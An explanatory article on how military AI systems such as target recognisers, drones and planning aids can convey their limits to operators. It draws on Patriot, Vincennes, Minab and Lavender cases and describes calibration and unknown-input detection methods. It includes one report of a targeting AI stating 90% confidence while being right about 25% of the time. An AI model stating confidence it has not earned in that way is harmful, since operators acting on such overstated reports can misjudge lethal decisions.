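# How military AI systems should communicate their limits to operators

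## What does it mean for a military system to communicate its limits?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in imagery, steer uncrewed vehicles and draft plans for commanders. Each of these systems works well under some conditions and badly under others. A system communicates its limits when it gives the people working with it usable information about what those conditions are and which of them apply in the present case. The subject is part of human-machine teaming, in which people and automated systems share a task and each adjusts to what the other does and can do. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a dedicated programme on the subject, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019).

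### Three kinds of system and their operators

Target-recognition software labels the objects in pictures, video or radar returns. The best-known example, Project Maven, began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to run computer vision, software that finds objects in images, on drone video that analysts had no time to watch. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how a yellow box appears around a possible target in a live feed and an analyst checks the label. That analyst is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system or acts on its output.

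Uncrewed vehicles move on the ground, in the air or at sea with varying amounts of human steering. Their operator is whoever launches and supervises them, and may soon supervise several at once. *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) reports that the US Army aims to have one soldier control many robotic platforms. Someone in charge of ten vehicles can't watch any of them closely, so they rely heavily on each vehicle to alert them when it gets into difficulty.

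A decision aid recommends or ranks options and leaves the action to a person. The Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that CSIS distinguishes from the recognition software feeding it, can rank the aircraft and other assets available for a strike. Its operators are the staff officers who work through the options and the commander who approves one. In a US exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Threat Beat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, and the speed is not much use to an officer who can't tell which ones would fail.

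These systems also pass their outputs to one another. A drone's recognition software, for example, sends its labels to the planning platform. A doubtful label can end up in a plan that looks certain, and the commander may never learn of the doubt.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later work still uses, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system or letting it act. People often say that operators "trust" a machine when they mean that the operators do what it recommends, which is reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example,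 an operator may trust an automatic controller fully and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

The other much-cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. According to *Trust Us*, a conference paper that compares the two definitions, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. So an officer might think equally well of a target recogniser in an exercise and in a war, but follow it only in the exercise.

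Operators can follow a system when it is wrong (overreliance) or reject it when it is right (underreliance). Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these errors misuse and disuse.

The standard example of overreliance is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, its satellite receiver lost its antenna connection, and the officers kept following the automated navigation. On 10 June 1995 the ship ran aground near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard, about 17 miles from where its watch officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, put the cost at about $7 million. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* recounts that the investigators named the officers' overreliance on the automated navigation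 as the probable cause.

As an example of underreliance, Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that during DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Such cases are harder to document than a stranded ship, because there is no record of what the tool would have got right if it had been on.

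Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which are more common when designers forget how rare the target is. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are tanks, and its software flags 90% of the tanks and 10% of everything else. It flags 9 tanks and 99 other vehicles, so 11 in 12 alarms are false. An operator could reasonably stop checking the alarms after an hour, but would then miss the tanks the software flags.

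The aim of communicating limits is appropriate reliance, which means that operators follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Much of the literature calls the operator's corresponding attitude "calibrated trust". This differs from calibrated confidence, which a machine has when its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

### The competence boundary: a desert drone in the snow

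A reconnaissance drone's software may have learned to recognise armoured vehicles from desert images, in which tan vehicles stood on pale ground with little cover. A commander then sends the drone over a snowy forest, where the vehicles are white and branches hide half of each one. Engineers call this difference between training data and conditions of use distribution shift. Unless someone has built in a check, the software keeps drawing boxes and attaching scores to them as it did over the desert.

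A system's competence boundary is the limit of the conditions under which it performs a given task well enough for its purpose. If *a(c)* is the system's accuracy at the task in conditions *c*, and *t* is the lowest accuracy acceptable for the purpose, the system is within its boundary wherever *a(c)* ≥ *t*. Weather and terrain change *a*. A new purpose changes *t*, which moves the boundary even if the software stays the same. If the drone is right 90% of the time in the desert, 60% in light snow and 30% in the forest, its boundary lies somewhere between the desert and the forest. An accuracy of 60% may be enough for deciding where an analyst should look next, but it isn't enough for deciding where to fire.

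Those numbers are invented, but the real ones are similar. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30% and recovered only after contractors retrained the models on fresh satellite images. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT* article on Maven cites a Bloomberg comparison in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, Maven about 60%, and Maven in snow 30%. Manson also found that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy at all, so these figures are better evidence of a large drop than of its exact size.

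The purpose part of the definition matters just as much. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson reports hearing people who were planning for a Pacific war argue that an algorithm that can only detect that something is there may be good enough in a patch of sea that civilian shipping has left. Nobody would accept such an algorithm in a city. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) makes a similar point about trust. A regular army unit might find a lethal drone highly trustworthy while peacekeepers find the same drone useless, because their missions differ.

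### Four links in a chain

For the drone's limits to make any difference to what happens, four things have to hold in a row:

1. The machine estimates its limits (its self-assessment).
2. It conveys the estimate to the operator.
3. The operator understands it.
4. The operator acts differently as a result.

In the forest example, the software measures how little the images resemble its training data, and the display marks the software's detections as unreliable. The operator realises that the forest may not be empty even if the screen is, and asks for a radar pass or a patrol before reporting the area clear.

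In one Air Force test, an experimental recogniser greatly overestimated its own accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report in the trade publication Defense One, describes how the system was trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then tested on data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. This is one general's account of one experimental program, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. In this case, a clear display would have given the operator a false number, and an operator who understood that number and acted on it would have done worse than one who ignored it.

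When the antenna cable came loose on the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver detected the problem and switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The failure was in conveying this change. The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change of mode, so it kept steering by the degraded position. BoatTEST's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, a weaker source from a boating site, adds that a brief alarm went unnoticed and that a small "DR" appeared on a display. The ship drifted off course for about a day, even though the information that the receiver had changed mode was technically available on the bridge.

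An operator can receive a warning and still misjudge how serious it is. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely a person's trust tracks a machine's capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. For example, the drone's operator might read "reduced performance in snow" and become only slightly more careful, when accuracy has dropped by two-thirds. Lee and See also call for trust to be specific. The operator should doubt the drone's recognition of vehicles without doubting its navigation, and should trust the recognition again once the drone is back over sand.

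An operator may understand a system's limits perfectly and still have no alternative to relying on it, because there is no second sensor, no time, or no authority to delay. When the algorithms failed, the American cell that supported Ukraine in early 2022 could gather more satellite images and press its contractors to retrain the models overnight, as Manson tells Bateman, but a platoon leader under fire can't do that.

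The chain works only if every link does, so modest weaknesses add up. If each of the four links worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time. A test of one link, such as whether users like a new display, therefore can't show that the whole system does its job.

### Before, during and after a mission

A system can convey its limits at three moments. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) takes this three-part division from a US Navy research call and builds a small demonstration around it with a humanoid robot.

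Before a mission, the commander must decide whether to assign the task to the machine. Frasca and colleagues' robot looks up how likely it is to succeed at an action. If it has no figure, it multiplies together the chances for each step, and it assumes 0.5 for a basic action it has never tried. That default is only a placeholder, so a sequence of five untried steps gets an estimate of about 3% whatever its real chance of success. At this stage, the reconnaissance drone can usefully report that its training images contained no snow. That warning is easiest to act on now, while the commander can still send something else.

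During the mission, the machine reports progress and departures from the plan. Forecasts made before launch become outdated as the weather or the task changes, or as other vehicles get in the way. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) therefore proposes that a robot compare what it predicted with what it observes, and reassess its chances of success when the two differ. A warning at this stage helps only if the operator can still intervene.

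Afterwards, the machine and its crew can review what happened and why, and correct the estimates for next time. That depends on somebody finding out which of the drone's detections were real.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much an operator can do with a warning depends on the role the system's design leaves them. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets out the usual terms, which come from weapons policy. With a human **in the loop**, as the 2020 edition words it, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human **on the loop**, the weapon can engage by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

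An operator in the loop can use a warning about every target, while an operator on the loop needs the warning early enough to stop the system. Once a weapon is running with nobody in the loop, there is no one to warn, so the commander can learn about its limits only before activation. After that, safety depends on abstention, which means the system declines to act and passes the case to a person. The directive calls for something similar when a weapon cannot complete its engagements in the time its commander intended. The weapon should then end them or seek further human input.

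Keeping a human in the loop guarantees less than it seems to, because a person can approve a target without checking it. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Many builders still say they keep a human in the loop. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to an operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says there is no public evidence that the Pentagon runs a large general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, inside an autonomous weapon.

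### Why military use is harder

Hospitals and airlines have dealt with imperfect automation for decades, and armies can borrow from them. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, expects armies to do so, but only with substantial adaptation. Wood calls military use the hardest case because time is very short, life-and-death decisions are routine, and soldiers often can't ask anyone for help.

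Besides conditions such as snow, a military drone has to deal with opponents who deliberately try to fool its camera. A tank crew with white netting will look for whatever the camera handles worst, so a list of the conditions in which the drone fails would be as useful to that crew as to the drone's own operator. The enemy also controls the supply of training data. According to the Defense One report, a car company can photograph as many pedestrians as it likes, while pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every angle are hard to come by.

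A military AI system's errors often go undiscovered. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a drone crew may never learn whether a shape under the trees was a tank. In Ukraine, the Maven algorithms could not assess battle damage because they could not tell a wrecked tank from a working one. Without feedback on outcomes, the system's estimates don't improve, and operators can't learn its limits from experience.

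Operators have little time partly because of the machines themselves. According to Manson's figures, reported by GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, or one every 17 seconds. Many people share the work, so no single operator faces that rate, but Manson judges that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

Finally, nobody can take back a strike. Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and no later correction to the system could help their crews. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Critics blame overreliance on AI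 for targeting errors in the war. They may be right, but showing it would take evidence of what the operators saw on their screens and did next.

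## What has gone wrong when operators misjudged a system's limits?

Official inquiries into shootdowns provide the best public evidence of what operators saw on their screens and what they did next. Two of the shootdowns involved Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which destroyed a British jet and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. To avoid hitting friendly aircraft, it relies heavily on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that those aircraft answer automatically.

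### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had followed its rules of engagement.

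Patriot could not reliably tell the aircraft from an anti-radiation missile. Its classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards an airfield met them. One of the criteria was the lack of an IFF reply. The crew may have treated the missing reply as separate evidence, although Patriot had already used it to assign the symbol.

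The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker evidence than usual that night that an aircraft was hostile. Coalition aircraft used both encrypted and unencrypted IFF codes, and the battery had not loaded the unencrypted ones. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

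The Tornado's IFF was broken, and its crew did not know. Ground staff had tested it before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The RAF had procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew can only use them if it knows the IFF has failed. A warning light in the Tornado might have helped more than any change to the Patriot's screen, and the head of RAF Strike Command recommended modifying the aircraft so that every type of IFF failure would trigger one.

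The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry judged that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Telling the crew that the same symbol could represent a descending friendly jet might well have saved the aircraft, if it had given them a reason to wait. But waiting is hard for people who think a missile is about to hit them. They would have needed to learn this limit before the war, and their training had included little on false alarms.

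### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened next. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

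On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot was killed. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

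By the UK account a crew decided to fire on the Tornado. Nobody decided to fire on the F/A-18.

This case involved two limits. The radar could not always distinguish interference from a missile, and a measure of the track's quality might have shown this. The operators' control was also limited. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. He needed a plain message that a ready launcher would fire at once. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a similar mistake about a mode, although they had a day to notice it.

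An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Even if the board was right about the evidence, the Army had not prepared its crews to look for it.

### A limit the Army already knew about

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found three shortfalls behind the Patriot friendly-fire incidents. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, which are meant to recognise friendly aircraft, performed very poorly. Air defence systems did not share enough data, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war in which almost everything in the sky was friendly.

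Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft, a low rate of about one per 20,000 sorties. But a crew looking at a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are right. Hawley counts 11 engagements in which Patriot fired at what it had classified as a missile, and two of those destroyed friendly aircraft, so about 18% were wrong. The British and American accounts mention only one target taken for an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. The arithmetic is the same as with the drone and the tanks. No one could have given the crews exact figures in advance, but planners knew that their own side would fly thousands of sorties.

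Specialists already knew much of this. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few other objects to hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, so the Army had moved the software outside its competence boundary. Hawley's early studies found the mode too "brittle" for use against ordinary air threats, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off.

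In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage every step. The Army was delighted with the results, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

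Information about Patriot's limits had existed for about 20 years, but the crews who needed it were taught by their organisation to trust the system without question. Better self-assessment by the system would therefore not have helped much.

Hawley argues more broadly that supervising an automatic weapon is harder than operating a manual one. Operators have less to do, so their skills fade and their attention drifts. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Training before the war relied on rote drills, which Hawley thinks made the operators brittle in the same way as the software. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. He wants users to accept that the system is fallible and to build trust through experience with difficult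 cases. He also wants developers to test with real operators while they can still change the design.

Hawley has a stake in having been right in 1992, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust the system. The British and US Army investigators shared information, so they were not fully independent.

The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and similar incidents still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

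After the second shootdown, the Air Force overcorrected by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at Patriot. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable one, so this underreliance could have let through missiles that Patriot would have stopped.

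### USS *Vincennes*: good data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving to attack.

A US Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending, and one had reported a military code. The investigators attributed the errors to stress and expectation. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, crew members interpreted later information to fit that identification.

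Aegis had limits too, since its radar could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. But its data on height and direction were right, and the crew relied on them too little, so a general warning that Aegis might be wrong would, if anything, have made matters worse. A better display could have helped. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout, and an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigation recommended looking at ways to show this more clearly.

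### The school in Minab

The attack on Shajarah Tayyebeh, a primary school in Minab, came on the first day of the war with Iran. According to Just Security, the school's block also contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says the news outlet Drop Site found at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media put the total at 182.

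No inquiry into the strike has been published. A general from outside Central Command, which carried out the attack, reportedly submitted a first version of his findings in April. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported in October that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections. Nearly everything known about the decision to strike therefore comes from anonymous officials and deserves less confidence than the Patriot findings.

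The best-supported claim is that the United States hit the school because of old intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an error on the target list was the probable cause, and later accounts agree.

In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a report that the military missed a note identifying one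 of the targets as a school.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders received the software's warnings about a limit and went ahead. Of the four links described earlier, only the last clearly failed, although the commanders may also not have grasped how serious the warnings were. Perhaps so many entries were stale that the alerts had become routine. Either way, another warning might not have stopped them. Abstention could have made a difference, with the platform holding back an old target until someone had checked it again.

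The role of AI is less clear. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons for them, according to the Arms Control Association. That doesn't establish that Maven picked the school. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) notes that a former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming it did, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes, including over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

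These accounts can be reconciled. A wrong entry can stay in a database for years without causing harm until faster targeting reaches it, and a clean, ranked list may make people less likely to ask how old each entry is. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplified existing failures and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. This is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't show what Maven displayed about this site, or whether that included the age of the intelligence. Maven's poor accuracy at recognising tanks in snow isn't obviously relevant, because nobody has reported that image recognition mislabelled the school.

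Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021 after a misidentification. The comparison helps guard against blaming the newest tool for every targeting disaster.

### Lavender: an error rate that officers reportedly accepted

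In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army approved it for wide use even though a check of a sample had found that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

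The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. No public inquiry has settled the dispute, and outsiders can't verify the 10% or 20-second figures.

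If the officers' account is accurate, they had an error rate for the machine and accepted it, so they did not overestimate it as the Patriot crews did theirs. Applied to all 37,000 names, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. An officer also can't tell from an average which one in ten is the mistake, and checking that someone is male will rarely reveal it. A score for each person might have directed attention to the doubtful cases, but only if officers had more than 20 seconds to spend on each of them.

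### What accident cases can and cannot show

Accidents are good evidence that a particular failure can happen, and a careful inquiry can show how. Hawley argues that specialists can predict the kinds of errors that operators of automated systems will make, but are very poor at predicting how many will occur or when. Accident reports also reveal little about frequency, such as how often crews rightly trusted Patriot or how often someone overrode a warning without harm. They rarely capture underreliance, so overreliance looks like the whole problem. Near misses would help, but those from the 1991 Gulf War survive only as anecdotes.

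The people who know most about these failures are often not allowed to discuss them. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and according to its public summary, there is often too little data to determine exact causes. In the Minab case, one of CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation, allowing only a handful of officers to see what participants told interviewers.

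It is also hard to say how much any one factor mattered. The Tornado inquiry lists eight contributory factors, from the aircraft's route to the missing codes, and correcting any one of several might have saved the aircrew. Poor communication of the system's limits is a strong candidate, but an inquiry can't test whether a warning would have made the Patriot crew wait. That would take an experiment in which some crews get the warning and others don't.

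## How can a target-recognition model estimate when it is likely to be wrong?

Target-recognition software attaches a score to every detection, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the detection has a 90% chance of being right. Showing operators this score would be the easiest way to warn them, but it wouldn't reliably tell them how likely an error is. Researchers have several ways to correct the score or add to it, and most of them work well until conditions change. These methods apply to software that picks from a fixed list of labels, while language models need other methods.

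### Where the score comes from

Most recognisers are neural networks, programs whose many internal numbers developers adjust until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. For each image, the network computes one number *z* per label, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

score(c) = exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

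Here *K* is the number of labels. If the logits are 2.2 for "tank" and 0 for "truck", the scores are 0.90 and 0.10. These scores look like probabilities, but they are calculated without checking how often the network is right.

Training can also inflate the scores. The penalty for each training image is the negative logarithm of the score on the correct label. This penalty keeps shrinking as the score approaches 1, so training can keep raising scores even after the network labels every training image correctly. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) drew attention to this problem by reporting that newer networks made fewer labelling errors than older ones, but their probabilities matched their actual accuracy less closely.

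Softmax also divides all of the probability among the labels the network was trained on, leaving none for an unfamiliar vehicle. If a network was trained only on tanks and trucks and the picture shows a tractor, the scores for "tank" and "truck" still add up to 1. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes this point about synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes.

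### Calibrated confidence and how to measure it

A machine has calibrated confidence if about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are right, about 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) credits to Naeini and colleagues. To compute it, testers sort the detections into groups with similar scores, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share that were correct, and average the gaps by group size:

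ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the groups *b*. Here *N* is the total number of detections, *n(b)* is the number in group *b*, *acc(b)* is the share of that group that is correct, and *conf(b)* is the group's average score.

Suppose a recogniser makes 500 detections. It gives 200 of them a confidence score of 0.9, and 140 of those (70%) are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. It gives the other 300 a score of 0.6, and 180 of those (60%) are correct, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of detections at each score: (200/500) × 0.2 + (300/500) × 0 = 0.08.

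An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 is more serious than it sounds because all of it comes from the high-scoring detections, which an officer is most likely to act on. A low ECE also doesn't make a recogniser useful. This one is right 64% of the time overall, so if it scored every detection at 0.64, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the operator decide which detections to check.

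Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. The usual rule is that the software's box and the true box must have an overlap of at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that this rule fails for tiny targets, using HIT-UAV, a set of infrared drone images in which a person fills 0.09% of the picture on average. If the true box is 4 by 12 pixels and the software's box is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically, the overlap is only 0.30, so a box that is clearly on the person counts as a miss. The same error on a box of 32 by 96 pixels gives an overlap of 0.87.

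A training method that used this rule was meant to improve calibration but made it worse. In the images where people stood out least from the background, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. Zhang and Su lowered the error by instead judging boxes on their distance from the true position, and a separate check on the boxes' centres supported the gain. A published calibration error therefore depends partly on how the tester defines a hit, and the appropriate definition may differ between aiming a weapon and telling an analyst where to look.

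### Rescaling scores on held-out data

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. Developers hold out some labelled images from training. They divide every logit by a single number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax, and choose the *T* that makes the scores best fit the held-out labels. The network doesn't change. With *T* = 2, the logits of 2.2 and 0 in the tank example become 1.1 and 0, and the score for "tank" drops from 0.90 to 0.75. "Tank" is still the top label, so accuracy stays the same.

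Networks can be underconfident as well as overconfident. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) fitted temperatures to three networks that classified drone pictures of fires, floods and other events. One network needed a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence, but the other two needed one below 1, which raises it. An operator who subtracts 20 points from every score would therefore judge some systems' reliability less accurately than one who takes the scores as they are.

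*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that errors in confidence can vary by class, object size and image region, so a single temperature can't correct them all. The method also requires developers to set aside labelled images, and *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that many real projects have too little data to do this.

### Disagreement among several models

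Developers can also build a deep ensemble by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. The average is often better than any one network's score, and the spread of the predictions gives further information about how likely the average is to be wrong.

Suppose five networks all give an image a score of 0.6 for "tank". The matching scores indicate that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because the vehicle is blurred. If three networks instead give 0.98 and two give 0.03, the average is still 0.6, but the networks disagree because the training data didn't settle how to label such an image. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training images could reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but not the uncertainty caused by the blur.

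The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard because they have beaten more elaborate methods in several independent comparisons. It adds that their advantage narrows once developers calibrate each network separately. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computing power of one, which is a greater burden on a small drone than on ground equipment. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* applies the method to cameras that watch for hostile drones, a task in which birds easily set off false alarms.

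### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar-input detection measures how much a new image resembles the training data, whereas the methods so far start from the network's scores. The software computes a strangeness score *s(x)* for each image *x*, and the developers choose a threshold *τ*. In *Open Horizons* (2025), the software outputs its top label if *s(x)* ≤ *τ* and "unknown" otherwise. With a lower threshold, it outputs "unknown" for more of the unknown objects, but also for more of the familiar ones.

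Researchers often summarise performance over all thresholds as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unknown object as stranger than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, ran such a test on infrared images of 11 vehicle types from a US Army collection called DSIAC. One network labelled the vehicle, and a second estimated whether it belonged to a known type. After training on seven types, the pair separated them from the other four with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a well-trained classifier that rejected images with low scores. When the known types were all tracked vehicles and the unknown ones all wheeled, the pair's AUC was 0.79 and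 the plain classifier's was 0.53, little better than chance. With wheeled vehicles as the known types, the pair rejected unknowns better than the plain classifier but labelled known vehicles less accurately (70% against 76%).

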